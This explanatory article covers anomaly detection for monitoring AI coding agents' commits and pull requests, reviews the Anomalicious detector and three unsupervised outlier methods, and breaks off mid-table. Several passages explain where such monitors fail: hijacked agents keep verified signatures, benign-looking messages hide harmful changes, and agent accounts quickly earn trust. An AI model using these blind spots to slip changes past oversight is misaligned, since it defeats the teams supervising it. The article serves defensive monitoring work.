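# Monitoring AI coding agents through anomaly detection on their commits and pull requests

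## What a commit shows and how an anomaly detector uses it

AI coding agents edit files, run tests and submit changes to a codebase with little human input. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor, Devin, Google's Jules and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Anomaly detection means learning what activity normally looks like and raising an alert when something departs from it by more than a set amount. Security researchers have worked on applying it to computer logs since the 1980s. It can also be applied to the changes coding agents submit, because each change has a time, an author, a description and a list of altered files. If an agent malfunctions, obeys an intruder or strays from its task, these records may look unusual enough for someone to notice.

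People can no longer read all the code that AI agents write. For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected changes from 1,226 established public projects. Claude Code's share of the changes they tested rose from 0.3% to 10.8% in the fourteen months to August 2026, counting only changes that carry its mark.

### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Most software teams keep their code in a version-control system, a program that stores past versions of the files. Git is the most common one. GitHub is a website that hosts Git projects, called repositories, and adds tools for reviewing changes to them.

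A commit is one recorded change. According to Git's documentation, it must contain the full state of the files, the ID of the commit before it (the parent), an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. Git computes the diff, which is the lines a change adds and removes, on request by comparing the commit with its parent, rather than storing it in the commit. Here is an invented commit from an agent asked to fix a rounding error in a shop's refunds.

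| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID | 7c41e0… |
| Parent | 2b9fd3… |
| Author and time | Ines Okafor, Tuesday 29 September 2026, 02:14 |
| Committer and time | Ines Okafor, the same minute |
| Message | "Fix rounding of tax on partial refunds", then four sentences of explanation |
| Last line of the message | Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Diff (calculated) | Refund code: 18 lines added, 6 removed. Refund tests: 41 added. Deployment settings: 1 added, 1 removed |

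Some of these fields are more reliable than others. Git computes the ID from the commit's contents, so altering a commit produces a new one with a different ID. Git may delete the old commit if no branch leads to it, so a monitor that needs a complete history has to copy commits as they arrive. The names and times come from the machine that made the commit, which may have a wrong clock or a false name in its settings. The message is the author's account of the commit's purpose, and Git does not check it against the diff.

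A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into another branch, usually the main one. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes its parts: a conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff on which reviewers comment. Pull requests are useful for monitoring because they come before the merge, when a reviewer can still reject the change, but some commits reach the main branch without one.

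The co-author line in the table is an agent signature, an explicit mark of agent authorship. Agents leave this mark in different ways. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot is the author of every commit its agent makes, the person who set the task is the co-author, and a line in the message links to the full session log. Since April 2026 the agent has also sealed its commits cryptographically, which GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) says gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Claude Code commits under the developer's name and adds the co-author line, which Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes as a default that users can turn off. A signature is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent took part, but a missing signature is weak evidence that none did.

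### What a detector can measure

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces the idea of detecting impostors by their habits to a technical report by James P. Anderson, who proposed looking for use outside normal hours and for abnormal frequency of use, data volumes and access patterns. These signs apply to commits with little change. The interpretations in the table below are plausible but unproven, and each has an innocent alternative.

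| Measure | What an odd value could mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency and timing | An agent stuck in a loop, submitting the same fix every few minutes; a stolen credential in use at hours when the account is usually quiet | A deadline, or a batch of tasks that someone scheduled overnight |
| Size | A loop that rewrites whole files; a job that has grown past what anyone asked for | Automatic reformatting, or a renamed folder |
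| Files touched | Work outside the task; an intruder with a stolen credential reaching for build scripts or stored passwords | A fix that really does need a new setting |
| Message | Identical text again and again from a loop; a description that does not match the diff | A new model version with wordier habits |
| Code style | A different person or agent behind a familiar account | A new formatting tool |
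| Review outcome | A run of rejected pull requests from an agent that has misread its task or keeps failing at it | A stricter reviewer |

The measures become available at different times. Size, files and message are available as soon as the commit is made. Style requires reading the code, and the review outcome may take days, by which time someone using a stolen credential has already done the damage. The measures also detect different problems. A runaway loop may produce two hundred commits that are each ordinary, so only their rate is anomalous.

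The unusual part of the invented commit is the single replaced line in the deployment settings, which a detector that measures only size and timing would miss. Sixty-odd changed lines are ordinary, and so is a long message from an agent. The hour would be strange if Okafor had been working herself, but it is weak evidence about an agent she started before bed.

### From the record to an alert

A detector's designer first has to choose the unit to score, which can be a single commit, an account's activity over an hour or a day, a repository, or a whole organisation. A commit-level detector could catch the odd deployment line, and an account-level one could catch the loop. A stolen credential used once in each of ten repositories may show up only in organisation-level scores.

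The detector compares new activity with a baseline, a record of past behaviour. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a university lecture, describes the simplest statistical method, which is to observe the system in its normal state, calculate the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, and alert on values more than, say, two standard deviations from the mean. Suppose an account makes 12 commits on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4. A day with 31 commits scores (31 − 12) / 4 = 4.75, well above the threshold of 2, so the detector raises an alert. If daily counts follow a bell curve, about 5% of ordinary days also fall outside two standard deviations. An organisation with 200 such accounts would then get around ten false alerts a day.

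Commit sizes do not follow a bell curve, though. In the data of Horikawa and colleagues, the median human commit in the most recent period changed 21 lines, but dividing their total of changed lines by their number of commits gives a mean of about 720. A few very large commits raise the mean this far above the median. They also inflate the standard deviation, so a threshold based on it can be too high to flag a suspicious change of 2,000 lines. Medians, percentiles or a logarithmic scale are less distorted by such commits. Beznosov himself lists data that do not fit the assumed curve among the weaknesses of the approach.

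Detectors usually combine several measures. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) combines them using rules whose thresholds come partly from a repository's own history. Other detectors feed the measures into an algorithm such as Isolation Forest, which gives a commit a high outlier score if a few random splits of the data can separate it from the other commits.

The threshold then determines which scores trigger an alert, and the alert has to reach a person who can act on it. This last step gets too little attention. A reviewer might need half an hour to dismiss an alert that gives only a score, but a minute if it also includes the reason ("first change to deployment settings from this account") and a link to the agent's session log.

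Teams can also decide in advance what they do not want, which Axelsson calls policy detection. For the refund commit, a rule that agents may not edit deployment settings would do better than any baseline. Such rules catch only what someone thought to forbid, and anomaly detection might catch the rest. But if the baseline keeps adapting, as Beznosov notes, an attacker may train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. An anomaly score measures only how far a commit departs from recent history, which may itself include bad commits.

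### Why an agent's baseline will not hold still

People's habits change too, but slowly. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median human commit message had 7 words in 2020–21, 8 in 2023–24 and 9 in 2025–26, so a developer's baseline can be left alone for months.

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and task, any of which can change overnight. According to Anthropic's settings reference for Claude Code, a short model name such as "opus" refers to the current default version. If the main model is overloaded, a backup model named by the user takes over for the rest of the turn. Two commits made an hour apart from the same account on the same project may therefore come from different models, even if the developer changed nothing. Users can also raise or lower how much reasoning the model does. Tool workflows change too. Horikawa and colleagues found an "Initial plan" line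 in 26.3% of Copilot's commit messages in February 2026 and in 8.8% two months later, after which the share recovered. A detector trained on messages with that line would have registered the drop as a change in the agent's behaviour, although the cause was probably only a change in how pull requests were merged.

An account's baseline can also mix work from many sessions, or from both people and agents. The account named Copilot made commits in 697 of the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied. Its "usual behaviour" is an average over thousands of sessions with different tasks and different people giving instructions, so one hijacked session would hardly change it. Claude Code's commits, by contrast, appear under the developer's name, so the account's history mixes the person's work with that of one or more agents.

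Narrower baselines help with this. A monitor could keep a separate baseline for each combination of repository and agent, and even for each model, since the co-author line names the model that made the commit, as the blog VelvetShark shows. But each baseline then has less data, and every new model starts with no history. Narrower baselines also don't help when the amount of work changes. If a team's pull requests double because it has given its agents more to do, the old baseline will keep producing alerts until someone replaces it.

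### Agent-made, unusual, harmful

Three questions about a change are easy to confuse: whether an agent made it, whether it is unusual, and whether it is harmful. Answering one does not answer the others.

Copilot's cryptographic signature is evidence only of authorship. If an intruder's text had steered the session, the commit would presumably carry the same "Verified" mark. The refund commit was made by an agent and is unusual because of one line, but whether it is harmful depends on what that line does. It might raise a time limit so that the new tests can finish, or it might send the shop's passwords to a stranger, and the record looks the same in both cases until somebody reads the line. Harmful commits can also look normal. If an agent introduces a subtle security flaw in a forty-line change to a file it edits every day, a detector that compares commits to a baseline would not flag it.

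An anomaly detector measures how unusual a change is, so its users are assuming that unusual changes are harmful often enough to be worth reading. A short calculation can test this assumption.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the detector is looking for harmful commits. *Recall* is the share of harmful commits that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless commits that it flags. (In studies of authorship, where the thing sought is agent-made commits, the false positives are human ones.) *Precision* is the share of flagged commits that really are harmful, which is what the person reading the alerts cares about. The *base rate* is how common harmful commits are among all commits. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

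$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose one commit in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 commits, the detector would flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. Its precision is therefore 0.9 / 100.9, or about 0.9%. Someone reviewing the alerts would open more than a hundred harmless commits for each harmful one.

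Raising recall to 100% would only increase precision from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in roughly 11,000 harmless commits. The base rate matters as much as the false-positive rate. If the same detector were used to find something that makes up 5.9% of commits, the share made by agents in the main test by Horikawa and colleagues, its precision would be about 85%.

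People tend to hear "1% false positives" and forget the base rate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection by imagining an office network with a million log records a day, twenty of them from real attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms long before that point. He admitted that his inputs were assumptions, as is the one in 10,000 above, but the conclusion holds even if they are quite inaccurate. Erbacher (2022) concluded in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem remained two decades later.

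*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its makers expected. They blamed the base rate, but still preferred to employ analysts to sift the false positives, because tightening the detector risked missing real attacks. Whether a team monitoring commits can do the same depends largely on its staff. A hundred alerts at ten minutes each take about 17 hours to review. A company that sees 10,000 commits a week could justify paying for that if one bad commit would do enough damage. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings wouldn't have the time, and would probably start ignoring the alerts, as Axelsson predicted.

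Studies of detectors often report *ROC AUC*, the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, both of which rise as the threshold is lowered. ROC AUC equals the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because it compares one positive with one negative, it doesn't depend on the base rate, and a detector with a high ROC AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when positives are rare. The best detector of agent authorship in *Agent or Human?* reached 0.859, yet only 33.2% of the commits it flagged were agent-made. Harmful commits are presumably far rarer than agent-made ones, so the only part of the curve that matters for detecting them is where the false-positive rate is a small fraction of 1%. ROC AUC averages over the whole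 curve, so it is a poor guide to performance in that range.

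## Anomalicious: rules drawn from a repository's own history

Anomalicious is an early detector of malicious commits, and its makers described every step from the measurements to the alert. Danielle Gonzalez of the Rochester Institute of Technology, Thomas Zimmermann and Patrice Godefroid of Microsoft Research, and Max Schäfer of GitHub published it in 2021, before coding agents were common in public projects. They designed it to catch people who slip malware into open-source code and didn't test it on agents. Its rules can still score an agent's commit, but they are based on the assumption that contributors behave like people.

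### What the tool measures

Gonzalez and colleagues' tool, Anomalicious, uses only the commit log and GitHub's data about the project. It never reads the code, so it works for any programming language. It goes through every commit except merges, records who changed which file and when, and computes five factors for each commit.

One factor is the size and shape of the change, which the tool breaks into seven properties: lines added, lines removed, files added, files removed, files modified, files renamed, and the number of file types. It calculates the mean of each property over the whole repository and, separately, over the author's own commits. A value two standard deviations from the mean counts as an outlier. The author's mean is useful because a change can be ordinary for the project but odd for someone who usually edits one file at a time.

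The tool also counts *sensitive files*, identified by fifteen file extensions such as .json, .xml, .yml, .jar and .exe. Most of these files contain settings, build instructions or compiled programs. An attacker who edits a build file can make a project run malicious code without changing its source code. The list is imprecise, since it covers every .json file unless the user narrows it.

For the file-history factor, the tool calculates the author's share of each file's past commits. Whoever has the largest share is the file's owner. Anyone with at least half the owner's share is a "majority contributor". The name is misleading, because 10% of the commits is enough if the owner made 20%. The remaining factors are whether reviewers rejected a pull request containing the commit and whether the author is trusted.

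Gonzalez and colleagues found no standard way to measure trust, so they wrote seven rules of their own.

| Trust rule | Broken when |
|---|---|
| T1 | The tool cannot identify the author's GitHub username |
| T2 | The account is younger than a set number of days |
| T3 | The author has made few other commits |
| T4 | This is the author's first commit |
| T5 | At least half of the author's commits fall on the same day |
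| T6 | The author's first commit is less than seven days old |
| T7 | Reviewers rejected at least half of the author's pull requests |

The numbers are the settings from the experiments, and users can change them. Anomalicious treats an author who breaks at least half of the rules as untrusted, and uses that result as one of seven decision rules.

| Decision rule | Broken when |
|---|---|
| R1 | The commit touches at least one sensitive file |
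| R2 | The author has never touched a set share of its files before |
| R3 | The author is neither owner nor majority contributor for at least 75% of its files |
| R4 | The commit adds an unusual number of files and touches none that the author owns or mostly wrote |
| R5 | A set share of the change properties are outliers |
| R6 | The author is untrusted |
| R7 | Reviewers rejected a pull request linked to the commit |

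The tool divides the number of broken rules by the total and flags the commit if the result reaches a threshold. Some rules don't apply to every commit. For example, R2 and R3 make no sense for an author's first commit. Being untrusted counts as breaking only one decision rule, so newcomers don't trigger an alert just for being new, and trusted authors can still trigger one.

Anomalicious does not use the hour of the commit, the wording of the message or the style of the code, all of which appear in the earlier list of measures. It would not flag a commit that adds a backdoor under a message describing a typo fix, unless something else about the commit was unusual.

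### The event-stream report

Gonzalez and colleagues illustrate the output with a real attack. In 2018 a stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to help maintain event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and the owner accepted. On 9 September right9ctrl added a dependency, another package that event-stream would download and run. A later version of that dependency carried code for stealing the contents of large Bitcoin wallets, according to *Details about the event-stream incident* by npm, the company that ran the package registry.

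The Anomalicious report on this commit begins with its score, the percentage of rules broken, which was 33.33%. The commit broke two rules, R1 and R5, so the tool must have counted six rules and left one out. The report also gives the commit message ("add flat map") and the four files, two of them sensitive, and lists three properties that were unusual for the author. The commit modified 3 files compared with an average of 1.31, contained 4 files compared with 1.69, and involved 3 file types compared with 1.19. A maintainer could read the report in under a minute and would know where to look.

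The report also labels the author "TRUSTED". But *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), by the security company Snyk, dates right9ctrl's first commits to 4 September, only five days before the one in the report. The tool could still apply the label because T2 and T6 count back from the day someone runs it, and Gonzalez and colleagues ran it long after the attack, when both the account and its first commit were old. A live run might therefore have done better. The commit would have broken T6, and if enough other trust rules had also failed, R6 would have raised the score to three rules out of six.

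It is less clear what a maintainer would have done with the alert. Snyk found that the added dependency was harmless until 5 October, when its publisher released the infected version. Someone who followed up the alert in September and read all the code would have found nothing wrong. The attacker was also the most active person in the project at the time, so someone else would have had to read the alert.

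### Few flags in one dataset, some detections in another

To see how many alerts the tool would raise in normal use, Gonzalez and colleagues ran it on 100 repositories of npm packages with no known malicious commits. The median repository had 418 commits. The tool flagged under 1% of commits in 56 of the repositories, under 2% in 86 and under 5% in 99. At a rate of 1%, the median repository would have had about four alerts in its entire history, few enough for a volunteer to handle.

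Gonzalez and colleagues then read all the alerts for Angular.js, a widely used framework for building web pages, where the tool had flagged 34 of 8,978 commits. Twenty of the 34 carried the project's "chore" label, which covers work on build tools and supporting packages, and ten of those only added or updated dependencies. Only five of the 34 changed the framework's own source code. The most common combination, found in 24 commits, was a sensitive file together with a file that was new to the author. The researchers thought a maintainer would want to know about such commits but admitted that the reports gave little insight into intent. Half of the commits referred to a merged pull request or an issue. These references had helped the researchers understand each commit's purpose, but the tool did not use them.

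To test detection, they needed repositories with known malicious commits, which are rare because owners usually delete the evidence. They found fifteen. One was event-stream, and another was minimap, a text editor add-on into which an employee of the software company Kite had inserted advertising. The other thirteen contained Octopus Scanner, malware that spreads through Java projects. The tool found the malicious commit in eight of the fifteen repositories (53.33%).

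The tool's detection of half the malicious commits and its flag rate of under 1% come from different tests, but the paper's abstract reports them in one sentence, so a reader could easily take them as a single result. The low flag rates come from the npm repositories, where a commit had to break half of the rules to be flagged. For the infected repositories, Gonzalez and colleagues lowered that threshold to 0.33, lowered the share of outlier properties needed to break R5 from 0.5 to 0.4, and changed the ownership setting.

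The event-stream commit's score of 33.33% is just above the lower threshold and well below the higher one. Its three outliers are 43% of the seven properties, enough to break R5 at 0.4 but not at 0.5. With the npm settings, the commit would probably have broken only R1, so the tool would have missed it.

The looser settings also produced more alerts. In the eight repositories where the tool succeeded, it flagged between 3% and 57% of all commits. It flagged nothing in four of the infected repositories, and so missed the malware, and flagged at least 1% of commits in each of the others. The published results for all fifteen add up to 114 flagged commits out of 2,347. Eight of the flagged commits were malicious, a precision of 7%, in a collection where malicious commits are far more common than they would be elsewhere. If one commit in 10,000 were malicious, the same recall and false-positive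 rate (about 4.5%) would give a precision of about 0.1%.

These figures make the tool look somewhat worse than it is. Most of the infected repositories were tiny, and eight had twelve commits or fewer, so a single false alarm adds a lot to the percentage. A few of the other flagged commits also deserved a look. In one, the author wrote that they had deleted a file when they had only renamed two. But the tool still flagged about 4% of commits in the two largest projects, event-stream and minimap.

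In both experiments, Gonzalez and colleagues tried several settings and kept those that gave the best results on the same repositories. For the npm packages, they made eight runs and kept the settings that flagged the least. Neither result shows how the tool would perform on a project it had not been adjusted to. R1 has a related problem, because Octopus Scanner first led them to include sensitive files. Octopus Scanner always alters an .xml file and adds a .dat file, both on the list, so the rule was nearly certain to fire on thirteen of the fifteen cases. The sample is also small, and detecting eight of fifteen cases is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

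An independent test gave worse results. Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories*, had to rebuild Anomalicious from the published description because its makers had not released the code. Their version found 5 of 19 backdoors and missed event-stream. It falsely flagged 3.96% of harmless commits overall, or 9.77% if every repository counts equally, and only 1.87% of its alerts were real. Six of the 19 repositories had only one commit, so the detector had no history to compare it with. Without those six, it found 4 of 13. Ganz and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and had less reason to make Anomalicious perform well, but theirs is the only one of these tests whose thresholds were not set on the infected repositories.

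*Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Commits in Software Repositories* also criticizes handwritten rules in general, since such rules can only describe attacks that their writers already have in mind. According to the paper, rule-based detectors quickly go out of date or raise many false alarms.

### Why commits from trusted authors got through

All seven malicious commits that Anomalicious missed in the original test came from authors it had labelled trusted. Six of them touched sensitive files, but they broke too few other rules to reach the threshold.

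The way Octopus Scanner spreads explains much of this. GitHub's *The Octopus Scanner Malware* describes how the malware infects a developer's computer, searches it for Java projects made with a program called NetBeans, and alters their build files so that it runs whenever someone builds the project. The developer then commits the altered files along with their own work. GitHub found that the repositories' owners were "completely unaware" of this. Because the developer makes these commits from their own account, and often to their own files, the rules about ownership and trust have nothing to detect. A hijacked coding agent would leave a similar record under its usual account.

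Short histories account for other misses. In any set of five numbers, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and in a set of four the limit is about 1.7. Gonzalez and colleagues judged five commits to be enough history for the outlier test, but with only five, a commit can just reach the threshold, and only if the other four are identical. The four infected repositories in which the tool flagged nothing had four or five commits each. The same limit applies when a commit is compared with its author's own average, so a new contributor's first few commits can hardly be outliers on that test.

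An attacker can also earn trust on purpose. An account named JiaT75 contributed to XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems, for two years before releasing a version with a backdoor in February 2024. By then the account was three years old and had written 17.4% of the project's commits, so it would have passed nearly all of the trust rules. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) searched XZ Utils and 19 similar projects for people who had risen unusually fast. One search was for contributors who began merging their own pull requests without review soon after joining, and the other was for people with a large share of the commits and a short time in the project. Each returned four people, JiaT75 and three with innocent explanations, such as a new lead maintainer who had met the previous one in person. One in four is far better than the precision of Anomalicious, but Nealon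 set the cut-offs knowing that the searches had to find JiaT75.

A stolen account is a different problem, because its real owner did deserve the trust. Participants in an industry meeting, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), pointed out that trusting a developer guarantees nothing about the developer's account. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, tried to detect impostors by comparing each change with the same person's earlier ones, using a model they had trained on the writing and coding habits in two decades of Linux commits. When they tested it on two forged commits from a 2021 attack on PHP, both ranked in the top 1.03% of the list for review. This method would not have helped against JiaT75, whose own habits were the baseline. It might also mistake a coding agent for an impostor if a developer starts using one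 and the commits still carry the developer's name.

### A harmless agent commit run through the rules

This example is invented, and the results come from applying the published rules by hand. On Monday a company creates a GitHub account called fernhill-bot for a coding agent and gives it access to a web shop's repository, which has 600 commits. On Wednesday the agent replaces an outdated logging library. Its commit modifies eight files: two .json files that list dependencies, one .yml settings file and five source files. By that evening the account has made 14 commits, 11 of them on Wednesday. Reviewers have not rejected any of its work, and the change is what the team asked for.

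The account is two days old, which breaks T2 at any sensible setting. Its first commit is less than a week old, which breaks T6, and 79% of its commits fall on one day, which breaks T5. Whether it breaks T3 depends on what the published setting of 0.05 means. If it means 5% of the project's commits, the account's 2.3% breaks that rule too, so four of the seven trust rules are broken and the agent is untrusted.

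| Rule | Broken? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1, sensitive files | Yes | Three of the eight files are on the list |
| R2, unfamiliar files | Yes | The account has touched none of them before |
| R3, ownership | Yes | It is not a main contributor to any of them |
| R4, many new files | No | It adds none |
| R5, outlier properties | No | The change is of ordinary size for the project and the account |
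| R6, untrusted author | Yes | Four of seven trust rules broken |
| R7, rejected pull request | No | Reviewers have rejected nothing |

The score is four out of seven, or 57%, which is enough for a flag even with the stricter npm settings. The published settings include an option to ignore file history for new contributors. If that option covers an account's first week as well as its first commit, R2 and R3 no longer count and the score falls to two out of five, or 40%. The commit would then be flagged with the looser settings but not with the npm ones. Either way, the harmless update scores higher than the event-stream attack did, partly because of when Gonzalez and colleagues ran their analysis.

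Suppose that Ines Okafor, the developer from the refund example, had run the same agent on her own computer, with the commits under her name. She has worked on the shop for years and has edited all eight files many times. The same diff would break only R1, score 14%, and trigger no alert. The trust and ownership rules would score her history, even though she may not have read any of the change.

The separate account would not stay untrusted for long, either. T6 stops applying after a week, and T5 stops once the agent has worked steadily for a few days. A busy agent soon owns many files, after which R2 and R3 seldom fire. Within a month or two fernhill-bot could pass as a trusted senior contributor, and it would keep that standing even if the team switched it to a new model or someone gave it a malicious instruction. A long record is some evidence of a person's character and skill, even though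 JiaT75 shows that someone can fake it, but an agent's record may describe a model that the team no longer uses.

Reviewers seem to have adjusted already. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents judging AI-written pull requests gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent than to the usual cues about authorship. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, reviewers assessing newcomers' AI-assisted changes rated the newcomers' actions during review, such as showing evidence of testing, above anything in their profiles. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may differ from what respondents do when their review queue is long.

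A team that wanted to keep a trust factor could attach it to the person who started the agent's session, who is already named in Copilot's commits. This would still disadvantage human newcomers, who break many of the same rules as fernhill-bot. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) discusses the reputation scores that some projects now build to cope with too many contributions, and warns that restrictions can most hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith.

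## Isolation Forest and two other outlier scores on five repositories

Some algorithms score commits by measuring how much each one differs from the rest. Unlike the rules that Gonzalez and colleagues wrote for Anomalicious, they don't require a description of what an attack looks like. These methods are *unsupervised*, meaning that they aren't given labels showing which past commits were bad. Nafiseh Soveizi, Tomás Candeias and Zhiming Zhao of the University of Amsterdam and Miroslav Zivkovic of the company Software Improvement Group compared three such methods in *Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Commits in Software Repositories* (2025). They looked for unusual commits of every kind, including attacks and large reorganisations of the code.

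### The commits and their features

The data come from five public projects: D3 (a library for drawing charts), Tfjs (machine learning in JavaScript), Redis and Cassandra (databases) and Airflow (a scheduler for data-processing jobs). The number of commits ranges from 321 for D3 to 17,691 for Airflow. All the commits date from April 2019 to April 2024, before coding agents were common, so people wrote most of them. The data exclude merge commits.

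Each commit was described by 17 features. Two are the message's length in words and its score on a standard readability formula. Five are the number of lines of code added, the number removed, and the sum, difference and ratio of the two. Nine concern files, such as how many the commit adds, deletes or renames and how many file types it touches. The last is the files' average depth in the folder tree.

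These features have very different scales, so Soveizi and colleagues converted each value to a Z-score, its distance from the feature's mean in standard deviations. Without this step, line counts in the thousands would outweigh file counts in single digits whenever an algorithm measures the distance between two commits. The conversion doesn't remove skew, so a few huge commits still lie far from all the others.

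The researchers then reduced the number of features separately for each repository, using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which the data vary most. For example, large commits tend to change many lines and many files, so one component might represent overall size. They kept enough components to cover 95% of the variance and used the feature weights in those components to choose which original features to keep. They also removed features that had a correlation above 0.90 with another, to avoid counting the same anomaly twice. This procedure can discard a feature that explains little of the variation among commits but would help identify a bad one. In many of the repositories it removed average file depth, which might have helped reveal a change in a part of the project that people seldom edit.

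### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a commit from the others. To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of commits, then picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest in the sample. Commits below that value go into one group and the rest into another. The algorithm repeats the split within each group until every commit is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A commit's path length is the number of cuts it takes to reach its final group.

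Outliers have short paths because a few random cuts are usually enough to isolate them. One Cassandra commit changed roughly 34,000 lines, removing more than 11,000 and adding about 23,000. If no other commit in the sample changed more than 2,000 lines, a random cut on total lines would fall between 2,000 and 34,000 about 94% of the time (32,000 / 34,000) and isolate this commit at once. A commit of 21 lines has many close neighbours, so isolating it might take a dozen cuts.

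Because a single tree depends heavily on luck, the algorithm averages the path length over many trees. Soveizi and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200. It then converts the average, $\bar h(x)$, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2\bigl(\ln(n-1) + 0.5772\bigr) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of commits in each sample, and $c(n)$ is roughly the expected path length in a random tree of that size. For $n = 256$, the default in Weka's *IsolationForest*, $c(n)$ is about 10.24. A commit that takes 5 cuts on average scores $2^{-5/10.24}$, or about 0.71, and one that takes 10.24 cuts scores 0.5. A score near 1 means almost any cut isolates the commit.

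The constant is needed because paths grow longer in larger samples. The researchers drew samples of 10%, 20% or 30% of each repository. In D3, the smallest sample has about 32 commits and a constant of about 6.1, so a commit isolated after an average of 5 cuts would score only 0.57.

### Local Outlier Factor

Local Outlier Factor compares each commit with its nearest neighbours instead of with the whole repository. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), showed why this is needed with an example of 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a single point just outside the tight cluster. That point is closer to the tight cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to each other, so any distance threshold that flags it also flags the loose cluster. In a repository, the tight cluster might be routine version updates that each change two lines. A fifteen-line update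 would then be odd, even though changing fifteen lines is ordinary for the project.

The algorithm treats the features of a commit $p$ as coordinates and finds its $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(p)$. For each neighbour $o$, it takes the actual distance $d(p,o)$ or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, whichever is larger. This *reachability distance* keeps two commits that happen to lie very close together from distorting the result. The *local reachability density* of $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance, and the outlier factor compares that density with the density around its neighbours:

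$$\text{lrd}(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\, d(p,o)\}\right)^{-1}$$

$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(p)}$$

If a commit's average reachability distance is 4 and each of its neighbours has an average of 1, the commit's density is 0.25, each neighbour's density is 1, and the commit's local outlier factor is 4. Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside a tight cluster have factors close to 1.

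If a commit has at least $k$ exact copies, its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours is zero and its density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues assumed that the data had no duplicates, and suggested counting only neighbours with distinct coordinates if it did. Commit data may well need this fix, since many commits change one line in one file, and an agent stuck in a loop may also repeat its commit message.

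### Histogram-Based Outlier Score

The third method looks at one feature at a time. It draws a histogram of each feature, finds the height of the bar that the commit falls into, and adds up the logarithms of the inverse heights:

$$\text{HBOS}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \log \frac{1}{\text{hist}_i(x)}$$

With base-10 logarithms and heights expressed as shares of all commits, a bar that holds 1% of commits adds 2 to the score, and a bar that holds half of them adds only 0.3. *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)* (Goldstein and Dengel, 2012) assumes that the features are independent of each other, which makes the method fast but less precise. Suppose that 5% of commits have messages under three words and 5% change over 1,000 lines. A commit with both traits gets the score of a 1-in-400 event, even if no earlier commit on the project has had both. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025)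 lists these missed interactions among the limits of HBOS and proposes an extension of the method.

The width of the bars also affects the score. If the largest commit changes 34,000 lines and the histogram has ten equal bars, the first bar covers everything up to 3,400 lines, so commits of 3 lines and 3,000 lines get the same score on that feature. Soveizi and colleagues tried both ten fixed bars and a method that adapts the bars to the data.

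### Scores without a clear standard of truth

Each algorithm needs a threshold to turn its scores into alerts. The researchers set it so that about 1% of the commits in each repository would count as anomalous, which is three or four commits in D3 and about 177 in Airflow. Over five years, Airflow's maintainers would have received about three alerts a month, which is manageable. But the researchers chose this percentage in advance, so a repository would get alerts on about 1% of its commits whether none or a tenth of them were bad. If one commit in 10,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, precision at this setting can be at most 1%.

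The table gives each algorithm's highest F1-score in each repository, with its highest ROC AUC in brackets. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only if both are high.

| Repository | Commits | Isolation Forest | Local Outlier Factor | Histogram-Based Outlier Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 321 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (0.94) | 0.75 (0.99) |
| Tfjs | 3,454 | 0.74 (1.00) | 0.34 (0.97) | 0.77 (1.00) |
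| Redis | 4,012 | 0.75 (0.99) | 0.31 (0.94) | 0.53 (0.99) |
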